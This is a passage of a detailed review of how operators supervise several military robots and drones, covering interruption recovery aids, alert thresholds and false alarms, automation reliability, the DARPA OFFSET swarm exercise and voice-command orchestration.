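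The number of robots clearly affected both the percentage of faults reported (F = 20.23) and the response time (F = 852). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With four robots, most people reported more than 70 percent of the faults whether or not they were interrupted, and the percentage fell with nine. The type of interruption had no detectable effect on either measure (F = 0.21, p = 0.81 for faults reported; F = 0.05, p = 0.95 for response time). Dahiya and colleagues give no standardised effect sizes, and a large F value does not show how many seconds a team of nine robots would add to the response time in another setting.

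Participants rated their workload higher with either kind of interruption than with none, and higher with messages than with questions about robots. These differences were significant except the one between robot questions and no interruptions for people watching nine robots (p = 0.115). On a 20-point scale, participants rated switching to the messages 2.79 points harder than switching to the robot questions, and resuming monitoring after the messages 3.20 points harder than resuming it after the robot questions.

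Interruptions made participants feel busier in Dahiya and colleagues' experiment, but the response times don't show that their work was unharmed. If a fault began during an interruption, the clock started only when the participant returned to monitoring. Suppose a robot circles for 20 seconds while its supervisor types a message, and the supervisor reports it 5 seconds after returning. The recorded response time would be 5 seconds, although the robot had been out of control for 25. The faults were also visible at a glance, and Dahiya and colleagues suggest that performance may have held up because the task needed only short-term memory. An operator interrupted halfway through a route has much more to remember. The workload result is still a reason to log unrelated messages separately from requests about the robots.

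### Markers, change lists and replay

Designers can help operators resume their work mainly by marking where they left off, listing what has changed, or replaying what they missed.

A marker, such as a note to send the route for robot 3 or a highlight on the last waypoint, preserves the operator's own plan. Writing a note takes time before the switch, and the operator in the example had only two seconds before answering the radio. Software that automatically highlights an unfinished route saves that time. Keeping the earlier task in view can also help. In an experiment by Ratwani and colleagues (2007), which Chen and colleagues describe, the window for the interrupting task was about 75 percent smaller than usual and so hid less of the main task. Participants resumed significantly faster, and eye tracking showed that they returned more accurately to where they had left off. However, a marker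 does not show what has changed since the operator left the task, such as a hostile vehicle moving onto the route.

To catch up after an interruption, the operator needs a list of changes or a replay. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared the two in a naval air-defence simulation. Thirty-five people watched a map with about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. In each of three 15-minute scenarios, the screen went blank without warning three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

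The first group had only the map and a panel with data on the selected aircraft. A second could replay everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. A third had the same replay with red triangles on aircraft that had changed. A fourth had the triangles on the live map but no replay. The fifth used a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit), which added each change to a table with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map.

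CHEX users reported changes 57 percent faster than people with no aid, missed none and made the fewest errors. The triangles on the live map also kept misses low, but they produced the most errors, because people could see that an aircraft had changed and had to guess how. Average times to report a change, leaving out the interruption itself, were:

| Aid | Change happened while watching | Change happened during an interruption |
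|---|---|---|
| None | 17 s | 23 s |
| Basic replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| CHEX | 1 s | 10 s |

People were slower with basic replay than with no aid. Replaying a two-minute gap took six seconds, during which they were not watching the live map, and they still had to spot the changes themselves at high speed. They reported only half of the changes made during interruptions. Yet they used the replay more than 30 times in each scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and did not use it less as the experiment went on. Asking operators which aid they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

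The table also shows why the extra delay after an interruption is a poor measure on its own. That delay was 6 seconds with no aid and 9 with CHEX, so a designer who looked only at the delay would reject CHEX, the better tool. CHEX users had a longer extra delay mainly because they were so fast the rest of the time, and because several changes were usually waiting when they returned.

St. John and Smallman later drew design advice from this and related experiments. Software should detect changes automatically, since people without an aid missed up to 48 percent of the changes that happened during interruptions and 30 percent of those that happened while they were watching. The list of changes should sit beside the map, not on top of it, and users should be able to sort it by importance or time. The advice was different for a simulated mission in which team members sent messages, because users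 did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until requested.

*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) argued that replay had done badly because of its design. Users could not choose which events to see, and the basic version did not highlight any. Scott and colleagues built a timeline with a bookmark for each event, such as a new threat or an aircraft changing its route. Selecting a bookmark showed the map as it had been at that moment. Another version could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

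Nine students each supervised four simulated aircraft for 35 minutes with one of the two versions or with no aid. Six times, they had to go to another room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. After half of the interruptions, they faced a simple decision in which only one action would work. The other decisions required some knowledge of what they had missed. In one case, a threat area had appeared on an aircraft's route and was moving south, so the better way round was to the north, which the current map alone would not have shown.

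Participants with either aid detected 90 percent of the events, compared with 75 percent for those without one. Recovery time did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.632). For complex decisions, people tended to recover faster with an aid, especially the bookmarks. For simple decisions, they tended to recover more slowly with an aid because they checked the bookmarks and the message history before doing something that was already obvious. Scott and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy on simple decisions as significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is just above their threshold of 0.1, which is already lenient. Accuracy on complex decisions did not differ reliably. Chen and colleagues call both kinds of replay effective in their review, but a study of nine students is too small to establish that.

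Change lists have worked less well when the operator has other work to do. In St. John and colleagues' experiment, people only had to look for changes. In another naval simulation, Hodgetts and colleagues had 62 students simultaneously judge which aircraft were hostile, rate how soon each hostile one would arrive, and fire missiles at them. One group had a change table modelled on CHEX, another had a display that placed aircraft on a timeline, and a third had no aid. Participants with either aid had longer resumption lags than those without one, made slow decisions for longer after an interruption, and defended the ship less effectively. Eye tracking indicated that people without an aid took in more of the screen, while those with one may have focused too narrowly because of the extra workload.

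The number of objects may help to explain the difference. St. John and colleagues showed about 50 aircraft at a time, while Hodgetts and colleagues never showed more than ten. Finding a change among 50 symbols takes much longer than finding one among ten, so a list can save more time. A soldier with four to eight robots has relatively few vehicles to check and several jobs to do, which is closer to the conditions in which the aids did harm. The list is more likely to help if the same screen also shows dozens of unidentified contacts.

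Participants in Scott and colleagues' experiment complained of clutter and suggested fewer bookmarks. They relied on bookmarks for threats and targets when making decisions, but used bookmarks for routine changes in aircraft status only to fill in a report afterwards. A short list for the robot crew might include a new contact near a route, a stopped robot, and an order that a robot has not confirmed. It could leave out waypoints reached on schedule.

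The budget shows whether such a list saves time. With 40 interruptions an hour, a list that takes 5 seconds to read and cuts the rest of the resumption lag from 20 seconds to 12 saves two minutes an hour. If the list takes 10 seconds to read, it adds 80 seconds an hour. A crew might still accept that delay if the list reveals a stopped robot or a new threat the operator would otherwise have missed, so a trial has to measure missed changes as well as time.

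## Deciding which alerts reach the operator, and when

In the time budget for eight vehicles, cutting requests by a quarter saved the operator as much time as removing two vehicles. Before the mission, designers and commanders should make most of the decisions about which requests to cut, because an operator with three robots in trouble has no time to rank alerts.

Designers can sort each type of event by how much harm a delay would do, how much time is left to act, whether a human can change the outcome, and whether the vehicle can resolve the matter safely by itself. It is easiest to start with the events the vehicle can resolve safely. The vehicle should handle these, and the control station should record them without interrupting anyone. If neither the vehicle nor the operator can change the outcome, as with a robot that has burnt out, the news matters only for the next plan and can wait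 for a pause. Designers can then rank the remaining events by the harm a delay would do and the time left to act.

The four steps of oversight show how long an alert can wait:

slack = time available − (t(understand) + t(decide) + t(effect))

The operator has to notice the alert before the slack runs out. If there is no slack when the event begins, the alert is useless as a request for help, and the vehicle needs a safe automatic response. For the crew in the valley, with invented times, the sorting might look like this:

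| Event | Harm from delay | Time left | What the operator can do | What the vehicle can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stuck behind cover | The mission slips | 10 minutes or more | Drive it out | Try reversing for 20 seconds |
| Battery at 30 percent | None until the robot can no longer get back | 40 minutes of running | Choose when it leaves | Return by a planned route |
| Possible target in a treeline | Perhaps severe | Unknown | Judge what it is | Stop and keep the camera on it |
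| Robot 60 metres from a boundary, at 3 metres per second | Severe | 20 seconds | Very little | Stop |

At the boundary, the operator needs 8 seconds to understand and 5 to decide, and the link and brakes take another 6, as in the earlier example. That leaves 1 second to notice the alert. The robot should therefore stop by itself and alert the operator at the same time. A warning at 300 metres would leave 81 seconds to notice, but it would also sound for every robot that was about to turn away.

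The battery alert can wait much longer. If the robot needs 12 minutes to drive back, 5 in reserve and 1 for the operator to respond, the alert can wait for 22 of the robot's 40 minutes. The stuck robot can also wait, but only because it is behind cover. If hostile troops could see it, it might have only seconds, so the rule has to account for the robot's position as well as the type of fault. The possible target is the hardest alert to rank because the time left depends on what the warm shape is, and nobody knows that until someone looks.

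### Four ways to interrupt

Once the events are sorted, the designer has to choose how each one interrupts. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes four methods, using the example of an operator who navigates an uncrewed aircraft while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission:

- at once: the agents make the operator stop navigating and deal with the event;
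- by negotiation: the agents announce that they have something, and the operator chooses when, or whether, to look;
- through a mediator: the agents report to another program, which works out when to let them through;
- on a schedule: the agents hold everything until a fixed time, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane compared the methods with 36 people, most of them university students. They played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy, and had to bounce each diplomat three times to save them. Tasks that involved matching coloured shapes interrupted the players and hid the game while it continued. Each trial lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 diplomats and 80 matching tasks.

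In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each matching task, and the player chose when to open it. The mediated version counted the diplomats on the screen and held matching tasks until there were few diplomats, without notifying the player that any tasks were waiting. Once more than six tasks had built up, it let tasks through even at the busiest moments. The scheduled version switched to the matching tasks every 25 seconds.

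Players saved the most diplomats with negotiation and the fewest with the schedule. They finished matching tasks soonest with immediate interruption, but also made the most matching errors and wrong key presses. They left the most matching tasks unfinished with negotiation and the schedule. In McFarlane's example, one participant saved 80 of 118 diplomats with no interruptions, 65 with negotiation, 46 each with the mediator and immediate interruption, and 39 with the schedule.

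The mediator's result is a reason for caution about letting software choose when to interrupt. Overall, participants did not save significantly more diplomats with the mediator than with immediate interruption. The mediator timed interruptions by the number of people in the air, which is a poor indicator of whether one is about to hit the ground. A station that estimates an operator's workload by counting active robots could have the same problem.

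McFarlane generally recommends negotiation, but recommends immediate interruption where small differences in promptness are critical. He is cautious about applying this widely because the experiment took place in a laboratory and its tasks did not affect one another. With military robots, a stuck robot may block the next one's route. Players tended to do best at the game with the method they ranked highest, but he reports no such link for how long they left interruptions waiting. A crew's favourite method may therefore be a poor one for boundary alerts.

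Of the four events, the boundary alert should interrupt at once. The stuck robot suits negotiation, with a mark appearing beside its icon so that the operator can finish the current route before opening the alert. The possible target also suits negotiation, but with a time limit, because players who could put tasks off left more of them undone. If the operator hasn't looked within, say, 40 seconds, the alert should take over part of the screen. The battery warning can go into a summary shown every 15 minutes, since the battery has 22 minutes of slack. A mediator is most useful for chat messages and routine questions, which it can hold until the operator has sent the route.

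Even an important message can do harm if it arrives at the wrong moment. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were going through their preflight checklist when a controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning of possible windshear. They never went back to the checklist after the call, and they crashed after taking off without setting the flaps.

### What a threshold costs

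A detector can send an alert when nothing is there, which is a false alarm, or fail to send one when something is there, which is a miss. Most detectors give each image a score and send an alert when the score passes a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

A demonstration on a range full of targets makes a robot's alerts look far more trustworthy than they will be on a patrol where targets are rare. Suppose the robot's software checks 1,000 images, and 10 of them contain a target. It flags 90 percent of the images with targets, which gives 9 true alerts, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, which gives about 50 false ones. Only about 15 percent of the alerts are true. If 100 of the images had contained targets, the same software would have produced 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so two-thirds would have been true.

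The next table shows the effect of moving the threshold. It assumes that the scores of images with and without targets follow two bell curves of the same width, which is the usual simple model in signal detection theory. It also assumes that each alert takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time, including the return to earlier work.

| Targets flagged | Empty images flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Missed targets | Share of alerts that are true | Operator's time |
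|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20% | 9.8 | 198 | 0.2 | 5% | 104 min |
| 90% | 5% | 9.0 | 49.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 29 min |
| 73% | 1% | 7.3 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 42% | 9 min |
| 43% | 0.1% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 81% | 3 min |

Raising the alert threshold so that the detector flags 1 percent of empty images instead of 5 percent saves the operator 20 minutes, but the detector misses an average of 1.7 more targets. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a missed target can do and how the operator would use the time saved. At the highest threshold, nearly all alerts are correct, but the detector misses more than half of the targets.

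### How false alarms and misses affect operators

False alarms and misses also change how people behave afterwards. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is taking silence to mean that all is well. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to later alarms late or not at all. Misses reduce reliance, so people go back to watching the raw video and have less attention for everything else.

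*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked where people looked while they flew simulated drones. Some had no automated monitor for system faults, some had a perfect one, and some had one that was right 60 percent of the time and erred mostly with false alarms or mostly with misses. According to a later summary by Chen and Terrence, frequent false alarms made people worse at dealing with the faults, while frequent misses did more harm to their other tasks. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, however, false alarms harmed the other tasks too, at least as much as misses did, perhaps because people lost trust in the whole system.

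Wickens and Colcombe found evidence for accepting more false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. When the researchers lowered the alert threshold so that false alarms went from equalling misses to outnumbering them four to one, compliance fell, but accuracy and joystick control improved. However, more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so at the lower threshold 42 alerts were true and 16 were false. The detector in the 1,000 images produces about 50 false alarms for every miss, and a result from pilots whose alerts were mostly true is weak evidence of how operators would cope with that.

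*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports the most relevant test for soldiers, in which 24 students took the role of a gunner. They looked for hostile soldiers around a simulated armoured vehicle while running a ground robot and answering questions over a speech link. Lights on the screen and vibrations around the waist pointed towards possible hostile targets, but the students had to find civilians without help.

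Both versions of the cueing system were right in 12 cases out of 20. The version prone to false alarms cued all ten hostile targets and gave eight false cues. The version prone to misses cued only two of the ten and gave no false cues. Participants found the following shares of the hostile targets:

| Robot task | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching video from a self-driving robot | 78% | 61% |
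| Checking still images from a self-driving robot | 55% | 53% |
| Driving the robot by hand | 64% | 50% |

The first version's cues pointed towards every hostile target, so participants must have ignored or mishandled some true cues. With the second version, they found most of their targets on their own.

Participants who rated themselves good at focusing and shifting attention did better when the system missed targets, while those who rated themselves poorly did better when it gave false alarms. Chen and Terrence suggest that the first group discounted the false alarms and kept searching when the system gave no alert, while the second followed the alerts and relied too much on the system when it gave none. Only 12 people used each version of the system, so the groups split by attention were very small. Still, the result suggests that an army cannot choose one type of error as the less harmful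 for all its operators.

Showing operators how confident the software is has produced disappointing results. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit for pilots from adding an amber "maybe" to the red alert. In their first experiment, the amber alert sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them when it was hard. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* likewise found similar performance with yes-or-no cues and graded ones. People used the aid's information inefficiently in every format tested, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions.

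### The 70 percent threshold and its critics

Designers often quote 70 percent as the minimum reliability at which a detector helps, where reliability is the share of all cases it gets right. The figure comes from a 2007 review in which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid. Below about 70 percent, people tended to do worse with the aid than without it. A bad aid would do little harm if people ignored it, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on one they would do better to ignore.

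In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated Wickens and Dixon's analysis for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They measured the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only its direction and whether it was significant. They estimated that harm gave way to benefit at 65 percent reliability, close to Wickens and Dixon's figure. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

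The evidence of harm is also narrow, since only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold. People in both studies were also doing other tasks, as a robot operator would be. An aid that was right 67 percent of the time helped a great deal in a simple visual search with no other task, but one that was right 80 percent of the time brought no improvement in one of the two flying studies. The threshold for a busy robot crew could well be higher than 70 percent.

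A detector's measured reliability also depends on whether the empty images it correctly ignores are counted. In the 1,000 images, the detector is right about the 9 targets it flags and the roughly 940 empty images it ignores, which makes it 95 percent reliable. A detector that never sent an alert would score 99 percent. If correctly ignored images are not counted, the first detector's reliability drops to 15 percent. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts. It scored above 72 percent when they counted all the aircraft pairs it had correctly ignored, and below 39 percent when they counted none.

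Recent work does not settle how reliable an aid must be to help. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85 and 96 percent reliability improved people's detection, but one with 60 percent reliability did not. These results fit a threshold of 65, 70 or 80 percent equally well. A crew also may not know how reliable its detector is on a given day. According to *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information (2024)*, current target classifiers do poorly in complex surroundings that their training data did not cover.

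A programme would learn more by testing its own crews with and without the detector, on all their tasks and with targets as rare as expected in the field. If it keeps 70 percent as a rough check, it should state how it counted empty images and report false alarms and misses separately.

### What soldiers want to hear

At a conference in October 2026, Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, who commands the U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence, criticised the growing number of iPads, data feeds and radios in helicopter cockpits, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He wants drones to send crews fewer reports by sharing sensor information with one another and steering around a threat without going "back to a cockpit on every single spot report" (a short message about something seen).

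Baker's model is the old pairing of an Apache attack helicopter with a Kiowa Warrior scout. The scout's crew, he said, "was not calling me every two seconds". But the crew were trained aviators who knew what he was trying to do and could judge what he needed to hear. A drone would need rules or training good enough to replace that judgement. Baker said the Army had already tested such behaviours, though Defense Daily does not report the results.

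Putting several sensors on each drone, as he requested, is more promising than raising the threshold. Suppose two sensors must agree before an alert is sent, each is as accurate as the detector above, and their errors are unrelated. Of the 10 targets in 1,000 images, the pair would flag about 8, with 2 or 3 false alarms, so roughly three-quarters of the alerts would be true. In practice the gain would be smaller, since smoke or foliage can mislead both sensors at once.

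Soldiers on foot also want less information, in a form they can take in quickly. Daniel Barber and colleagues, at the University of Central Florida and the Army Research Laboratory, asked soldiers how a robot teammate should report to them. The soldiers preferred condensed text summaries but valued having several formats, according to Mobility Engineering's *Soldier-Robot Team Communication*. They also benefited from channels other than the screen, which makes sense for someone who has to watch the ground ahead. A useful report might read "Robot 2, possible vehicle, treeline north, holding", with a vibration to announce it and the image one tap away.

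The study also favours having robots report less often when the soldier's main task is harder. That would spare a busy soldier some interruptions, but if several robots got into trouble together, reports would become less frequent when there was most to report.

### When the filter hides too much

A filter also determines what the operator can oversee. Chen and colleagues reproduce a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual control to a computer that ignores the human. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human as necessary. At level 8, it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9, only if its own rules call for it. A station that requires human approval for every route could still operate near level 9 if its filter hides facts that would make the operator object.

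Even an accurate filter can make people more likely to miss what it leaves out. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, reliable cues helped gunners find hostile targets, but the gunners noticed significantly fewer of the neutral figures, which had no cues. If the same happened in the field, an operator might find an armed man sooner but overlook the farmer beside him.

A control station shouldn't hold alerts without telling anyone, as McFarlane's mediator did with tasks. It can show a small count of held alerts and the age of the oldest, which the operator can check at a glance. The count should lead to a log of suppressed alerts that lists the time, the vehicle, the event, the rule that held the alert back and what the vehicle did instead. An entry might show that robot 3 got stuck at 14:06, reversed twice and drove on at 14:07. If the log shows that the same robot got stuck and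 reversed free nine times in an hour, the operator has a reason to change its route that no single alert would have provided.

The station should also offer periodic summaries, because a log read only after the mission does little for oversight during it. In the 1,000 images, raising the threshold from the 5 percent setting to the 1 percent setting removed about 41 alerts, of which an average of 1.7 were real targets. At 2 seconds per image, the operator could review those 41 images as a page of thumbnails in less than a minute and a half during a quiet spell. The review could reveal a parked vehicle or a dug-in position that is still there, but it would not help against a target that needed an answer within 30 seconds.

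Some alerts should get through whatever the operator is doing. A reasonable list would include a boundary breach, a robot moving without an order, a vehicle that has stopped reporting, and a failure of the alert filter. Neither the software nor the operator should be able to switch these off during a mission, though the operator needs a way to silence the sound once someone is dealing with the problem. The list has to stay short. Operators soon learn to dismiss an alert that is usually false, even one they cannot turn off. Before adding an alert, the designers should therefore check in the trial log how often it would have sounded and how often it would have been true.

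## Choosing how operators give orders and see what the robots are doing

An operator usually responds to an alert by giving an order. The type of order the control station accepts affects how long this takes and how soon the operator can discover that the robots have misinterpreted the order.

Suppose the crew in the valley has to search an orchard 240 metres long and 120 metres wide. Each of the four robots can see a strip 30 metres wide, so each takes one strip. The operator could drive the robots by hand, place waypoints for each one, describe the search in ordinary words, or choose a play, a predefined group behaviour that the operator can adjust and send to several vehicles.

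Driving one robot along its strip at 2 metres per second takes two minutes, so an operator who corrects the steering every two seconds makes 60 inputs per robot. To set a waypoint route, the operator selects the robot, places perhaps six points and presses send, for a total of eight inputs. For the play, the operator chooses "search area", taps the four corners of the orchard, accepts the robots that the software proposes, and presses send. The spoken order takes one sentence and one tap to approve the plan. The table also shows the inputs for eight robots in an orchard twice as wide.

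| Method | Inputs, four robots | Inputs, eight robots | Where a misunderstanding becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 240 | 480 | On the video, as soon as the robot turns the wrong way |
| Waypoints | 32 | 64 | On the map before sending, if the operator checks every point |
| Play | 7 | 7 | On the map before sending, except for the play's built-in rules |
| Plain language | 2 | 2 | Only in the plan that the software shows, or else when a robot moves |

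The shorter methods leave more decisions to the software. An operator who drives by hand makes every decision but has to ignore three robots while steering the fourth. With a play, the software follows set rules to decide which robot takes which strip, how the robots pass each other and what they do at a locked gate. Crews can learn those rules in training, but a bad rule can misdirect all four robots with one tap, whereas a misplaced waypoint affects only one. When the operator gives orders in plain language, the software also decides which play the operator meant.

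### One commander and a hundred robots

Plays have worked in the field with much larger groups of robots. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held six field exercises at U.S. Army urban training sites under its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's part in the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team used small drones and ground robots costing about $750 to $3,900 each.

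A single "swarm commander" gave the orders from a room with no view of the robots. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table, and used two hand controllers to turn and enlarge the model and select things on it. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan made up of plays, such as surveying the outside of a building or exploring its interior. The commander started each part of the plan by pressing a virtual button, and could add more plays during the mission. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares this to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and adjusts it to the weather, the players and the defence.

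The commander could name individual vehicles for a play, choose a labelled group, or leave the choice to a program called the dispatcher. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that the dispatcher passed orders to the vehicles and relayed their reports to the commander's display. It could choose vehicles that were close to the target and had the right equipment. Naming vehicles gave the commander more control but took longer. At one point, the commander issued a single play intended for nearly sixty vehicles.

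The robots did most of the routine work themselves. They planned routes, avoided obstacles and tried to clear traffic jams. Drones flew back to the launch area when they finished a task or when a simulated enemy disabled them. Disabled ground robots drove to a "medic" if they knew where one was. A drone with a low battery could call a replacement to take over its task. If a vehicle stayed stuck, the commander could send a "nudge", which made a drone climb a little and plan a new route. Adams attributes much of the commander's capacity to the robots' ability to recover without help. However, a support crew on the ground still changed the batteries and watched for accidents.

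About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate mental, visual, listening, speaking and physical workload from 1 to 7. The commander also rated stress and fatigue. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into an estimate of overall workload, and 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

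Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in the overload range, or about half an hour in total. The paper's figure of 3.2 percent is apparently the ratio of overload estimates to normal ones, not their share of the total. Overloads were short but frequent, occurring in eight of the 12 shifts with data.

The busiest shift was on 16 November, when important visitors watched and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. The commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and 16 percent of the estimates from that period were overloads. After the visitors left, the figure fell to 5 percent. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander used 103 different vehicles during the rest of the shift. That total would have been below 100 without the simulated vehicles, and it is not the number moving at once.

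The most useful lesson for designers is that plays had made it easier to give orders, but the commander still had to work hard to understand the state of the fleet. The highest workload estimate, 70, came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active, disabled or in need of batteries. That is a small part of a long shift, but about seven times as long as the operator had to stop the robot heading for a friendly position. Workload also rose while the commander prepared a play, but Adams says it dropped sharply once the play had gone out, and that launching a prewritten plan barely changed it.

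The workload estimates are rough. The commander could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the software used a fixed value for visual workload, and one commander had said this was the largest part of the load. The noise meter failed during every shift, and random values based on the good readings filled the gaps. Stress also raised the commander's heart rate. On 16 November, the software reported physical overload in someone who was not exerting themselves nearly enough to explain it. Some recorded overloads may therefore have been stress, and the software could have missed visual overload. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the software, though the two scales are not directly equivalent.

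Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with an emphatic yes. But only two people served as commander. Both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Rain forced the team to hold four of the 12 shifts in a hotel conference room, with only simulated vehicles. At the training site, printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, so the robots didn't have to tell enemies from civilians by their appearance. The workload figures also don't measure how many problems the commander missed or how long the robots waited for help.

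The exercise shows that expert users could run this fleet on these missions. A newly trained soldier might manage far fewer robots, especially if the robots needed help more often or the mission required identifying real people. Not every OFFSET team gave the work to one person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team with five roles, in which the commander planned the mission and an operator directly controlled the swarm.

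### Giving orders in ordinary words

A menu of plays includes only the options its designers thought of. The Pentagon wants operators to describe what they need instead. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit launched a prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch input into orders for a mixed fleet (DIU, 2026). Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, said people should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

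Firms had until 25 January to enter. Those selected had to be ready for the first test within ten days, and harder stages would follow over the next six months, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. A firm that failed a stage would drop out, and no new firm could join after the first stage. DIU said successful firms would move straight to follow-on contracts. On this schedule, the last stage would have ended around August 2026. The announcement and the guidance for firms came out before any tests, so they are evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, not of how well the software works.

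The guidance includes sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". It also requires the software to show realistically what the vehicles are doing and whether the operator can reach them, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This is as important as interpreting orders correctly, because an operator who wrongly believes an order has taken effect has no reason to check.

A day after the announcement, the Pentagon released a video of a lead drone directing three others against simulated tanks. The drone software firm Auterion told Breaking Defense that one person had chosen the targets and left the details to the software. The demonstration is evidence that software can coordinate a small group of drones, but it doesn't show how well software can interpret an order in plain English.

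Software could turn a spoken sentence into machine orders. A speech recogniser converts the sound into text, and a language model turns the text into a structured order specifying which vehicles should do what, where, when and within what limits. Separate software then checks the order against the map, the vehicles' battery levels, the boundaries and the operator's authority. These checks should follow fixed rules, because a language model that misreads an order may also miss the error when checking it. A planner works out the routes and shows them to the operator, who approves or corrects them. The vehicles then confirm receipt of the order.

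Each step can introduce an error. A speech recogniser may transcribe "send two to the wall" correctly, but the operator could mean two robots or robot 2. "Stay off the road" could forbid the robots only from driving along the road, or from crossing it too. The rule checks would stop a route that crossed a boundary, but if the robots may enter both orchards, the checks would not catch a route to the wrong one.

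In a harder example from the guidance, vehicles must hold their position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses. If they used the detector from the earlier example, in which only 15 percent of alerts were true, most of their reactions would be to false alarms. A vehicle might also save its battery by switching off the camera that watches the line. An officer would rely on a human crew to settle these points sensibly or ask.

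Read-back, in which the receiver repeats an order before carrying it out, catches some of these errors. If the station replies "searching the orchard", the operator can tell that it recognized the right word, but not that it chose the right orchard. An outline of the orchard and four routes on the map would show both. But the operator would then have to look at the map, which reduces the benefit of voice control. According to Breaking Defense, soldiers want to keep their hands on their weapons and their eyes on their surroundings.

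Read-back also takes time. If an operator needs 5 seconds to speak an order, 8 to check the map and 2 to confirm, each order takes 15 seconds. For a search that is already on the menu, speaking would be slower than the play's seven taps, which take about 10 seconds at a second and a half each. It would still be much faster than placing waypoints, which would take 48 seconds. At 20 spoken orders an hour, checking and confirming would take 200 seconds, as much as the resumption lag after ten short radio calls in the earlier budget.

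A station could combine the two methods by letting the crew use a sentence to select a familiar play and fill in its settings. They would already know how the robots behave in that play, so they would have less to check. The station should also require less confirmation when a mistake would do little harm. "Stop" should usually take effect at once, because an unnecessary halt is generally less harmful than a late one. A robot crossing open ground under fire is an exception.

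### Explaining what a robot is doing

Once the robots are moving, the operator needs to know what each one is doing, why, the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. Suppose robot 3 turns away from the orchard gate. A useful display might read: "Going round by north wall. Gate blocked. Four minutes to orchard. Ground beyond wall not yet seen." The operator needs the reason to tell a sensible detour from a fault, and the expected time to judge whether the rest of the search should wait.

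When the commander pointed at a vehicle on the OFFSET display, an icon showed its current task, battery level, equipment and whether its data were up to date, and the map showed its planned route. The commander could not tell from this information whether a returning vehicle had finished its task or been disabled, and workload peaked when the commander tried to work this out for many vehicles at once. A summary such as "12 returning: 7 finished, 5 disabled" would have shown this directly.

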